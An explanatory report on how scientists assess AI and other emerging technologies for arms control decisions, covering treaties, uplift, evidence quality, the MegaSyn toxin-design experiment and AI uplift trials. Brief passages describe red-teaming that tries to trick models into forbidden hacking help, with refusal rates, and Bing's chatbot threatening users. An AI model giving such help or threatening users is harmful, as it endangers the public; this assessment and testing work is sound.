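# Scientific assessment of emerging technologies for arms control decisions

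## Arms control decisions and the technical questions behind them

In arms control, states agree to limit the development, possession, transfer or use of weapons. The term includes disarmament treaties, which ban a whole class of weapon. The officials who negotiate and update these limits need scientists to advise them on what a technology can do, who could use it, and how it would change the risk of war or of harm to people. They need this advice repeatedly because chemistry, biology and computing keep changing after a treaty's text is settled.

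*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) sorts arms control agreements by the stage of a weapon's life at which they apply. Non-proliferation agreements, such as the one on nuclear weapons, are meant to keep states from getting the underlying technology. Bans, such as those on landmines and cluster munitions, don't restrict the technology but forbid states to develop, produce or stockpile the weapon. Other treaties cap the number of weapons a state may have, and others restrict how weapons may be used in war. Some limits rest on political declarations, custom or tacit understandings rather than treaties.

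States usually compete in military technology without any agreed limit. One reason Scharre and Lamberth give is that the openness needed to reassure a rival can also reveal weaknesses in a state's own forces.

### The kinds of decision

Governments first have to decide whether to start talks. That depends heavily on how useful they think the weapon is, because states seldom give up something that offers a decisive advantage. Early estimates of usefulness can be poor. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described Russia's new hypersonic weapons as "invulnerable" to missile defences. Russia first fired one of them, the Kinzhal, in Ukraine in March 2022, and two months later the top US general, Mark Milley, said that apart from its speed he saw no really significant effect from the small number used. Bugos (2023), in *Arms Control Tomorrow*, reports both statements. A government considering negotiations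 in 2018 had Putin's claim but no battlefield evidence. Governments also disagree about how much evidence to wait for before they act.

Once talks begin, negotiators must define what they are limiting. Scharre and Lamberth conclude from the history that simple limits hold best, such as "no gas", which every soldier understands. But a simple limit often depends on a technical fact. One international rule forbids weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect, such as shards of glass, because surgeons struggle to find and remove them and the extra suffering brings no military advantage. Definitions also fail for technical reasons. Early in the twentieth century, states agreed to limits on submarine warfare and aerial bombing that were poorly suited to how crews operated submarines and aircraft. Navies and air forces held back at first, but gradually stopped doing so because of the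 practical difficulties.

A narrower and more frequent decision is whether to add an item to a control list, which names materials or equipment that states must declare, open to inspection or license for export. The chemical weapons treaty has three such lists, called Schedules. For Schedule 1, the strictest, members consider whether anyone has developed, produced, stockpiled or used the chemical as a weapon, or whether it otherwise poses a high risk because of its potential for forbidden uses, according to the *Science for Diplomats Annex on Chemicals with Functional Group Table* (2019) from the OPCW, the organisation that runs the treaty. The test for Schedule 2, as reproduced in the NACWC's *Annexure on Chemicals*, covers a chemical's toxicity, its other weapon-relevant properties, and whether it can serve in the last reaction step towards a listed agent. Diplomats need a toxicologist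 and a process chemist to answer these questions.

States must also decide how to verify that others are keeping to the limit. A state can make chemical or nuclear weapons in secret, so limits on them may need formal inspections. For other weapons, governments rely on their own intelligence services. In both cases, someone has to work out what traces the forbidden activity leaves and whether an instrument or inspector can distinguish them from those of permitted work.

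Lastly, when a new technique appears, states must decide whether an old rule still covers it. They are now arguing about this over autonomous weapons. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines these as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Russia holds that the existing laws of war already govern them. A majority of the governments that met in Geneva in November 2026 answered that those laws were not designed for automated targeting decisions, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. Much of this legal dispute depends on the factual question of how well a commander who switches on such a weapon can foresee what it will hit.

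### Three treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any weapons and production plants they have. It has the strongest institutions of the three treaties described here. Its *Article VIII* sets up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has one vote, takes the main decisions. An Executive Council of 41 members, elected for two years, oversees the treaty between sessions. A Technical Secretariat employs the inspectors, who may not take instructions from any government. The inspectors monitor the destruction of stockpiles and visit chemical plants. They can also carry out a "challenge inspection" when a member requests one, and investigate alleged attacks. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26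 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) describes a network of outside laboratories that analyse the samples and must keep passing proficiency tests to stay in the network.

The Biological Weapons Convention is older, having entered into force in 1975. It bans the development, production, acquisition, transfer and stockpiling of biological weapons, and its members understand it to rule out their use as well. Members make decisions by consensus at their meetings. They have no counterpart to the OPCW and no inspectorate, so a state that suspects another of cheating has no standing team of experts to send. In a message summarised in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the convention also lacks a permanent body to assess scientific developments and a way to verify compliance.

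The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works differently from both. It is a framework with five protocols, which cover undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Most of its rules restrict how armies use a weapon, though some go further. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, and it has no organisation or inspectors of its own. Its Group of Governmental Experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017. Delegations to the group speak for their governments, many of them through diplomats and lawyers, so despite its name it is not an independent scientific panel.

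### Dual use and the general purpose criterion

Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and armies have used it to kill people. It is a standard example of dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military or hostile uses. Most toxic chemicals are potentially dual-use, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* points out, and so is much laboratory equipment and biological knowledge. This makes it hard to write a ban as a list of substances. Listing chlorine would interfere with water treatment, but omitting it would leave chlorine weapons legal, along with any poison invented after the list is closed.

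The drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention got round this with what lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Under the definition in the treaty text that the OPCW publishes, every toxic chemical, and every precursor (an ingredient for making one), counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are:

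- industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful work;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military purposes that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including riot control.

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemicals according to their intended use, so a new nerve agent developed as a weapon is illegal even if it appears on no list. The Convention's Schedules only identify the chemicals subject to routine declaration and inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention similarly bans biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification.

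Under the criterion, a poison designed with AI would be unlawful as a weapon, because the definition applies to toxic chemicals "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". But applying the criterion still requires scientific assessment, because inspectors cannot see intentions. They must judge from a plant, its stocks and its records whether the types and amounts of chemicals make sense for the stated purpose, which can mean knowing how much of a toxic compound a pesticide maker needs in a year. The treaty's definition of a weapons production facility also depends on quantities. It can include a plant making an unlisted chemical with weapons potential if the country has no permitted use for more than one tonne of that chemical a year. It excludes a plant where a listed chemical is an unavoidable by-product, provided that the chemical makes up no more than 3 per cent of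 the output and the site is open to declaration and inspection. Applying these figures requires current knowledge of the chemistry and the market, since both change.

Other questions concern what the treaty's definitions cover. Its definition of harm includes "temporary incapacitation", but law enforcement is a permitted purpose. Members argued for years about what this meant for chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as strong sedatives, which the treaty never mentions by name. Much of the argument was about how far apart the dose that puts a person to sleep and the dose that kills are, and whether anyone can control the dose in a room full of people. Another question concerns shells left over from 1925 to 1946. The treaty treats them more leniently if they have decayed too far to be usable, but the OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* notes that members have yet to agree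 how to determine this.

Some entries on the lists name a family of related molecules, which spares the drafters from listing each substance separately. A new compound's structure then determines whether it belongs to the family. If it falls just outside, the general ban still applies to it as a weapon, but the routine inspections that might have revealed it do not.

### Review conferences and the consensus rule

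Members of such treaties can take up these questions at review conferences, usually held every five years, where they examine how the treaty is working and may agree on changes in practice. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its reviews to take relevant scientific and technological developments into account. The Biological Weapons Convention will hold its tenth review conference in 2027. According to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), a working group has spent four years preparing recommendations for it in seven areas, including science and verification, and had five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session.

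A conference's decision rules affect what it can do with a scientific finding. Under a consensus rule, a decision passes only if no participating state objects. The Conference of the Chemical Weapons Convention first seeks consensus, but it can vote if that fails. The chair defers the vote for 24 hours and keeps trying for consensus, after which two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. In 2018 the members voted to have the Secretariat identify who had used chemical weapons. Russia called the decision illegitimate, partly because only 82 of the 193 members had voted for it (Orakhelashvili, 2020). Under a consensus rule, Russia's objection alone would have blocked the decision.

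The CCW has no such option, and this mattered at its review conference in November 2026. Support for action was broad. On 29 October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. A draft under discussion proposed negotiating a protocol on these weapons by 2028.

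*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed on the last night of the talks. Løvold openly favours a treaty, but his account of the drafts is specific. At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". In Løvold's account, the dispute was over wording and legal status, and it is not obvious that any new finding about the weapons would have changed the result.

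States can also use the rule to prevent discussion of a subject. At earlier CCW meetings, some states prevented substantive debate by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2025). Russia blocked the agenda at the opening of the 2026 conference.

### A missile and an AI model

Hypersonic missiles are fairly easy to assess. Bugos defines them as missiles that travel at least five times the speed of sound. Governments pay for them, and they have no civilian use. They take years to develop, and their builders eventually have to test them in flight, where other states' radars and satellites can track them.

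AI has none of these advantages. Bugos calls it an "umbrella term", and the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology and their potential impact* (2025), the Secretary-General's survey for the General Assembly, says that no universally agreed definition exists. The same model may write software, help a chemist plan an experiment and sort surveillance images. Private companies build most of the leading models, so much of the knowledge of what they can do sits outside governments. New versions arrive within months, so the CCW's experts will see several generations during one two-year mandate. AI is also hard to observe from outside. A trained model is a computer file that its owner can copy without anyone noticing, and a drone whose software chooses the target can look just like one that waits for a human operator. Scharre and Lamberth think an absolute ban on military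 AI is probably infeasible for reasons like these, above all because the technology is so widely available. They see more hope in rules for specific uses, and each use would need its own assessment.

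## What it means to assess a technology on evidence and in context

News of a new technology usually reaches a government as a test result: a program has outscored specialists on an exam, say, or a drone has found its target without a pilot. An official deciding whether to restrict the technology needs to know a good deal more. Between the test and any change in the risk of war or harm lie several separate claims, and some can be true while others are false:

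1. The technology can do a certain thing in a test.
2. A particular actor, such as a state, an armed group or one person, can obtain it and make it work.
3. It lets that actor do something better than the means they already had.
4. Existing defences do not cancel the gain.
5. The result affects security enough to matter for the agreement in question.

The claim about the test concerns capability, which is what a technology has been shown to do under stated test conditions. The other claims concern context, meaning the users, skills, materials, defences, military setting and existing alternatives that determine what a capability leads to. To check these claims, an assessor needs a threat model, an explicit account of who would cause harm, by what steps and with what resources. Without one, the assessor cannot settle the claims, because a national laboratory and an amateur will get very different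 results from the same tool.

### What each claim needs

Capability is the easiest part to measure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. To use such a result, an assessor has to know which version of the model the testers used, what tools and safeguards it had, and how hard they tried to get the best out of it. A score may overstate a model's ability because the test questions were in its training data, or understate it because the testers did not draw out all the model could do. Outside groups have reportedly got more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had found, by building extra software around them.

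Whether someone can obtain and use a technology depends on price, licences, materials and skill. Many AI tools for biology are free to download. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that rated 23 per cent of the best-performing tools as having high misuse potential, and 61.5 per cent of those were fully open source. But downloading a tool does not give someone tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions do not fully convey. The best evidence on skill comes from watching people who resemble the actor in the threat model try to do the work.

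Fears about access can also turn out wrong. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, recall that experts once worried that 3D printing would let people make equipment for chemical or biological weapons without going through export controls. By 2022 the technology had not developed as they had feared.

The claim about existing means is about uplift: how much better a person or group performs a task with the technology than with the tools they already had. In the terms of reference for its working group on AI, the OPCW (2026) asks "what can be done now that was not possible before?" During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers in Switzerland had reconstructed a working copy of the new coronavirus in their laboratory 33 days after its genetic sequence became available in a public database. The capability was impressive, but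 Brackmann and colleagues point out that its misuse becomes a concern only once making a virus is easier than getting a natural sample, or if someone wants to alter the virus. Measuring uplift takes a controlled comparison between people who have the technology and people who don't, and the result depends on what the second group can use instead. A chatbot may look very helpful compared with no help at all, but much less helpful compared with an internet search.

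Evidence about defences has to come from defenders, and it goes out of date. The published virus sequence also let drug companies start on vaccines soon after it appeared. Bengio and colleagues list other defences against biological attack, including screening of orders for synthetic DNA, disease surveillance and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs. An assessor would have to weigh these against any gain for the attacker. In cybersecurity, they consider it uncertain whether AI will benefit attackers or defenders more.

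Assessing the last claim requires judging how states and armed groups will behave. Military analysis, intelligence about plans and the history of similar weapons can all inform that judgement, as can tests such as whether a weapon gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. The answer also depends on the arms control agreement in question. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention already prohibits a new poison as a weapon, but inspectors may have more to look for.

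If any one of the claims fails, so does the case for concern, at least for that actor at that time. A negative finding about an AI model should therefore include the date and the model's version number.

### Ranking the evidence

The table below roughly ranks six kinds of evidence by how much a government can learn from each about real-world harm, from most to least.

| Kind of evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
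|---|---|---|
| Field use | What happened when real users met real defences | Comes late, and the cause may be unclear |
| Controlled trial | Whether people do a task better with the technology than without it | Often small, uses harmless stand-in tasks, dates quickly |
| Intelligence | What a particular state or group has, plans or has tried | Outsiders cannot check it, and sources vary greatly |
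| Benchmark | How a system scores on a fixed set of tasks | Leaves out materials, hands-on work and opponents |
| Theory and modelling | What is possible in principle, and which steps look hardest | Misses practical obstacles |
| Expert judgement alone | A best guess where nothing better exists | Depends on which experts give it |

Intelligence is the hardest type of evidence to rank. A captured test record is nearly as good as field evidence, while a rumour from one informant may be weaker than a benchmark result. On its own, expert judgement ranks last, but every assessment uses it because someone has to decide how far the results of a trial with students apply to a trained chemist.

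The ranking also depends on the claim. A benchmark is direct evidence of what a model does in a test, but almost no evidence of whether an army could use it. Field use is a poor guide to rare disasters. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which launched successfully nine times before breaking apart on its tenth launch in 1986. The nine successes helped persuade engineers to neglect the warnings they had.

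The most informative evidence about chemical and biological weapons is often missing, for reasons unrelated to the size of the risk. Bengio and colleagues explain that a realistic study of how AI could help with weapons work might break national security laws or weapons treaties, and that publishing its results could help an attacker. Researchers therefore study harmless substitute tasks, such as making a medicine or growing a low-risk bacterium. States classify much of what they know, and companies choose what to release. According to Casper and colleagues, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong after its Bing chatbot sent threatening messages to some users in 2023. An assessor who finds little evidence of a danger has to ask who could have looked for it and published the results.

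### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up and describe no real group or weapon. Suppose a group has to complete four steps to cause harm: make a plan, obtain materials, build something that works, and use it before the police intervene. Its chances of success at these steps are 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, each being the chance that it completes the step once it has completed the earlier ones. Its chance of completing all four is the product:

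0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003, or 3 in 1,000.

If an AI model raised the group's chance of success at planning from 0.5 to 0.9, a planning benchmark would show a dramatic improvement, but the overall chance of success would rise only to 0.0054. A model that helped only with building, and raised the chance of success at that step from 0.1 to 0.4, would raise the overall chance to 0.012. The building model would improve its step by fewer percentage points than the planning model (30 rather than 40) but would multiply the overall chance by 4 rather than 1.8.

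This happens because improving one step raises the product by the same factor, and a step with a chance of *p* can improve by a factor of at most 1/*p*. Perfect planning would only double the overall chance, to 0.006, while perfect building would raise it tenfold, to 0.03. Help matters most at the bottleneck, the step where the group is most likely to fail. Assessors should therefore look for the bottleneck before they decide what to test, especially since the easiest things to test in a chatbot, such as factual knowledge and written plans, may not be what stops people.

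Two complications weaken the lesson without overturning it. First, a general-purpose model may help a little with everything. If it raises each of the four chances by half, the overall chance reaches about 0.015, which is higher than with the building specialist. Second, people try again. A group that can make ten independent attempts at building, each with a 0.1 chance, has about a 0.65 chance of at least one success, and its overall chance rises to almost 0.02. A tool that only reduced the resources lost in each failure could have this effect without improving any single attempt.

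A more serious problem arises when the four numbers come from separate studies of different people. Multiplying them then assumes that the steps are independent, so that success at one does not change the chance of success at another. In practice the same training or money often helps with several. For example, if obtaining materials (0.2) and building (0.1) are independent, 2 per cent of groups manage both. But if every group that is able to build can also get the materials, 10 per cent manage both, and the overall chance is 0.015 instead of 0.003. At the extreme, if the groups able to build can also do everything else, it is 0.1, more than thirty times the original estimate. Multiplying can also make the estimate too high, for example if the secrecy that protects a group from the police makes it harder to buy materials. Assessors can correct for this by estimating each chance only among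 groups that have completed the earlier steps, or by doing the calculation separately for each type of actor.

Small errors also multiply. If each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, the true answer may be anywhere between about 0.0002 and 0.05. The calculation is much more useful for identifying the bottleneck than for producing a figure for a minister to quote.

### The drug-discovery experiment

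In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues published an experiment that people still cite in debates about AI and chemical weapons. Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, co-organises a conference on scientific developments that could affect the chemical and biological weapons treaties. The experiment began when the organisers asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, the small American company where Urbina and Ekins worked, to talk about how someone might misuse drug-discovery software.

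The company had a program called MegaSyn that proposes new molecules and scores them. Normally it marks a molecule down if a model predicts that it is toxic. Urbina and Ekins made the program reward predicted toxicity instead, and steered it towards compounds resembling the nerve agent VX. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000 molecules that met the score they had set. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* reports that these included VX itself and other known warfare agents, which were not in the training data. The model predicted that many of the new molecules would be more toxic than VX.

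This is good evidence for a narrow claim, that people who know a drug-design program can easily use it to search for poisons. It does not establish whether the new molecules are toxic. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of computational drug design, makes the same distinction. The figure of 40,000 is a count of predictions, and stricter scoring would have made it smaller. The program also produced known agents, which suggests that it was searching a dangerous region of chemical space, although its operators had directed it there. But the new molecules were unlike the compounds used to build the toxicity model, which makes predictions about them less reliable.

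The team did not make any of the molecules or check whether a chemist could make them. Nobody tested whether any would stay stable in storage or whether an attacker could deliver a harmful dose. As for who could repeat the work, Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that it took a 2015 Mac, open-source data and a little programming. But the people who did the programming were professional drug designers.

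The experiment is weakest as evidence of uplift. Brackmann and colleagues, including Cédric Invernizzi, who also worked on the original paper, note that ways of making the traditional agents are known and partly published, so an attacker would find it easier to make those than to develop something new. They still call the result a wake-up call. An actor who wanted a substance on no control list might value a new molecule more highly, but that is a different threat model, which the experiment did not examine.

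Outside experts disagreed about the implications. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that such programmes have repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not work in practice. She thought regulation could be premature until someone had shown that the technology could readily help to produce weapons. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University replied that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the work. Both can be right, since the technology could speed up the start of a programme without easing the later steps, where past programmes ran into trouble.

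Nobody is likely to settle this by experiment. Urbina and Ekins chose not to narrow the list or test anything on it, and the bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe said they were right to stop. The demonstration that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked for would come close to weapons development, so assessors have to rely on the record of past programmes and on harmless substitutes.

The paper reached officials quickly. Ekins lists a meeting with the White House science office and National Security Council in March 2022 and a talk in June to the Australia Group, an informal group of governments that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials. He also lists an invitation to an OPCW workshop and a phone call from the FBI. These contacts suggest that officials paid attention to the paper, but they don't show that it changed any rules.

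Some later accounts of the result left out some of its qualifications. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, wrote in a policy paper that the software had been "able to find 40,000 toxins". It argued that such systems, together with chatbots, had substantially lowered the expertise that chemical weapons require. But the toxins were only predicted, and the experiment did not test whether the software reduced the expertise needed. An entry in an AI incident database, OECD's *AI System Generates 40,000 Potential Chemical Weapons in Hours* (2022), keeps the word "potential", though its summary was written by an AI and it does not represent the OECD's official view. Bengio and colleagues are more careful. Evidently referring to the same work, they say only that researchers repurposed a tool for reducing toxicity to increase it instead, then discuss the legal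 barriers that prevent anyone from checking how well such designs work.

### Stating confidence and disagreement

An assessor has to convey both how probable each claim is and how good the evidence for that estimate is. A government told that a development is unlikely might reasonably fund more research if there is little evidence, but not if the claim has been tested thoroughly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the US intelligence agencies both distinguish probability from quality of evidence, and both define their probability terms numerically, but their definitions differ. In the climate panel's reports "likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, while for American intelligence analysts it means 55 to 80 per cent. A diplomat who receives advice from both kinds of expert has to know which definition each is using.

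Assessments of AI tend to be less formal. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) warned that in many cases it offered no confident view, because scientists were still working towards a consensus. The 2026 edition conveys uncertainty mainly by describing the evidence and the experts' positions. Bengio and colleagues write that some experts think equipment, regulated materials and difficult procedures remain serious obstacles for novices who want a biological or chemical weapon, while others think AI makes the work somewhat easier than the internet alone does. They also write that the debate depends on whether AI mostly makes existing experts more efficient or brings in people with little prior knowledge. This is more useful to a negotiator than being told only that experts differ, because she can see which study to ask for and which actors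 a rule would need to reach.

In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they "could not rule out" that the models would help novices to make weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its tests had found no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the company's threshold for dangerous knowledge, but the company could not rule out that further testing would find some. Such conclusions depend on the strength of the tests as well as on the model's abilities. Small trials can rule out very little: if 30 people attempt a task and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be almost 10 per cent, by the usual statistical standard. A developer would therefore act often if it acted whenever it could not rule out a danger, but might never act if it waited for proof. How to weigh unnecessary safeguards against missed dangers is a policy choice, and assessors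 should say when they have made it.

### Acting early or waiting for proof

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the basic problem of timing, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can change its course cheaply but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, people and industries depend on the technology, and changing course has become slow and expensive. In arms control, those who depend on it include armed forces that have bought the weapon, trained with it and planned around it. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that can be reversed if they turn out badly.

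The "evidence dilemma" described by Bengio and colleagues is closely related to Collingridge's dilemma. Policymakers who act too early on AI may entrench measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed to serious harm. Collingridge assumed that waiting would at least bring knowledge. The speed of AI development makes the dilemma worse because that knowledge may always be about the previous generation of models. Bengio and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies quickly became outdated as models improved. A government that orders a two-year trial before deciding may therefore get precise results about an obsolete model.

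One response is to insist on good evidence anyway. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued in 2024 that if policymakers want to make heavy commitments, the risks they act on should meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues quote this passage alongside similar statements, including Governor Gavin Newsom's explanation for vetoing a Californian AI bill, that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Supporters of this view want research on marginal risk (in effect, uplift), meaning the danger that AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. The case for this standard is strong for treaties, because they are hard to amend and a ban aimed at the wrong thing could burden medicine or industry for decades. If countries had negotiated a treaty on 3D printers in response to the early fears, they would have spent years on a danger that had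 not materialized as of 2022.

Casper and colleagues reply that demands for proof have been used before to delay action. Tobacco companies and the fossil fuel industry spent years telling governments that the science was too uncertain to act on. Casper and colleagues also argue that the evidence is skewed, because researchers study what is easy to measure and much AI research comes from the companies that regulation would affect. They object that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had company ties that it did not disclose. A general note about unlisted affiliations was later added to the article.

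Casper and colleagues propose separating two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, and the paper accepts that limited evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone them. Process rules govern how developers work, for instance by requiring them to register large models, assess risks and report incidents. Limited evidence is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing information. The two camps partly agree here. By 2025, advocates of evidence-based policy were also citing the tobacco industry as a warning and asking governments to encourage testing before release and give outside researchers legal protection.

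The proposal is less persuasive when applied between states. Casper and colleagues consider the burden of registering AI models practically negligible, since at worst companies do some unnecessary paperwork. But a government that has to declare its military AI systems to a rival may fear exposing weaknesses. In arms control, a rule meant only to gather information can therefore be as hard to negotiate as a limit on the weapon.

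A middle course is to agree in advance on what evidence will trigger what response. Parties who disagree about whether a danger will appear may still agree on what to do if it does. The leading AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have adopted rules of this type for themselves. Each defines levels of dangerous capability at which extra safeguards apply, and in 2025 all three released models with such safeguards. Each company still judges for itself whether its model has reached a given level. States are unlikely to accept that from one another, so a treaty would need testers whom all sides trust. The response would also need to start without a new vote, because under a consensus rule a state that disliked the test result could block the response by denying that the trigger had been met.

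The trigger would also have to refer to one of the claims in the chain. A benchmark score is available early and cheaply, but a model could score well while the real bottleneck remained, and the treaty's members would then be bound to act on a false alarm. Confirmed use of the technology in an attack would leave little doubt, but it would come too late for the first victims. A controlled trial lies between the two. Members might agree, for example, to meet within 60 days if two independent laboratories found that untrained people completed the hardest step of a harmless stand-in task several times more often with AI than without it. Because this trigger would oblige members only to meet, it would be easier to accept, and easy to reverse if the alarm proved false.

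## Measuring what AI systems add to weapons-relevant work

Evaluators measure what an AI system adds to work on weapons in four main ways. They give it questions to answer, have specialists try to get dangerous help from it, compare people who use it with people who don't, or let it attempt a whole operation in a simulation. Governments see many more test scores than trial results because a set of questions may take hours to run, while a laboratory trial with human participants can take most of a year to run and publish.

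### Knowledge benchmarks

To run a benchmark, evaluators give a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and score its answers as a percentage, which they can compare across models and dates. Götting, Medeiros and colleagues built one such benchmark, described in *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), with 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratory work. Specialists answering questions in their own fields, with internet access, got 22.1 per cent right on average. OpenAI's o3 got 43.8 per cent and outscored 94 per cent of the specialists.

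So a model that outscored nearly all the specialists was still wrong more often than right. A novice following its answers at the bench may be less likely than a specialist to spot the bad ones. The score also doesn't measure whether a user knows what to ask, because experts wrote the questions, and no benchmark covers materials or hands-on work.

Benchmarks for hacking come closer to the real task, because real hacking is also done on a computer. Since 2023 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research organisation that tests advanced models, has used 95 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model typically has to break into a small system or take apart a program to find a hidden piece of text. On the hardest ones OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent on average and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s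 Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026). The institute regarded that gap as within the margin of error, despite the article's headline. Each challenge is a separate puzzle, so a high score does not show whether the model can carry out dozens of linked steps across a network.

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, reports that OpenAI's model of that name scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of whether it can turn software flaws into working attacks, but 39.0 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The older flaws may have been in the model's training data, or the newer ones may be harder, and the two scores aren't enough to tell which. Either way, the original test could no longer measure any improvement.

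A harder test can still show differences between models. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, tried GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges built from real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of them (38 per cent), while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15 per cent). GPT-6 Astra left most of the challenges unsolved, so the test can also measure gains in the next model.

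### Expert red-teaming

In red-teaming, specialists play the adversary. They get a goal and have hours or weeks to pursue it with a model. Afterwards, they list what the model got right and wrong and judge how much its help would have mattered. The 2022 drug-discovery experiment was an informal red-teaming exercise.

Red-teamers can find dangers that no question-writer thought of, but their results depend on who they are. An expert recognises good answers at once and discards bad ones, so the model may seem more useful than it would be to a beginner. An expert may also dismiss help that a beginner would value, because she already knew it. Red-teaming also leaves the physical steps untested, because nobody carries out the plan.

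Companies red-team models both to find out what they can do and to test whether their safeguards hold, and readers of their reports need to distinguish the two. OpenAI tested Astra on a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of them, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result measures safeguards, and Astra could refuse every request and still be just as capable. The remaining 8.5 per cent also matters more than its size suggests, because an attacker can keep trying and will reuse whatever worked.

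### Uplift trials in biology

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model, give both groups the same task, and have assessors score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. The result is an estimated difference between the groups, with a range of uncertainty. Because the biological tasks are harmless substitutes or plans on paper, even the best trial does not test the last steps of an attack.

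In January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND, an American research institute, published one of the first such studies, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. In its main comparison, twelve small teams planned a fictional attack, four using only the internet and eight also using a chatbot. Experts scored the plans for feasibility, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. With so few teams, however, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

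OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, from the same month, was larger, with 100 participants. Fifty had doctorates in biology and laboratory experience, and 50 were students. Half of each group used only the internet, while the other half also had GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, the average score with GPT-4 was 0.88 higher among the experts and 0.25 higher among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both studies scored only written work, so neither tested whether participants could do the laboratory work.

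The research group Active Site tested that part with 153 novices between June and August 2025. Hong and colleagues report the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Participants used either the internet alone or the internet and AI models, on tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the whole sequence of core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

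The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without. Chance alone would produce a gap that big about six times in a hundred. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (well over double).

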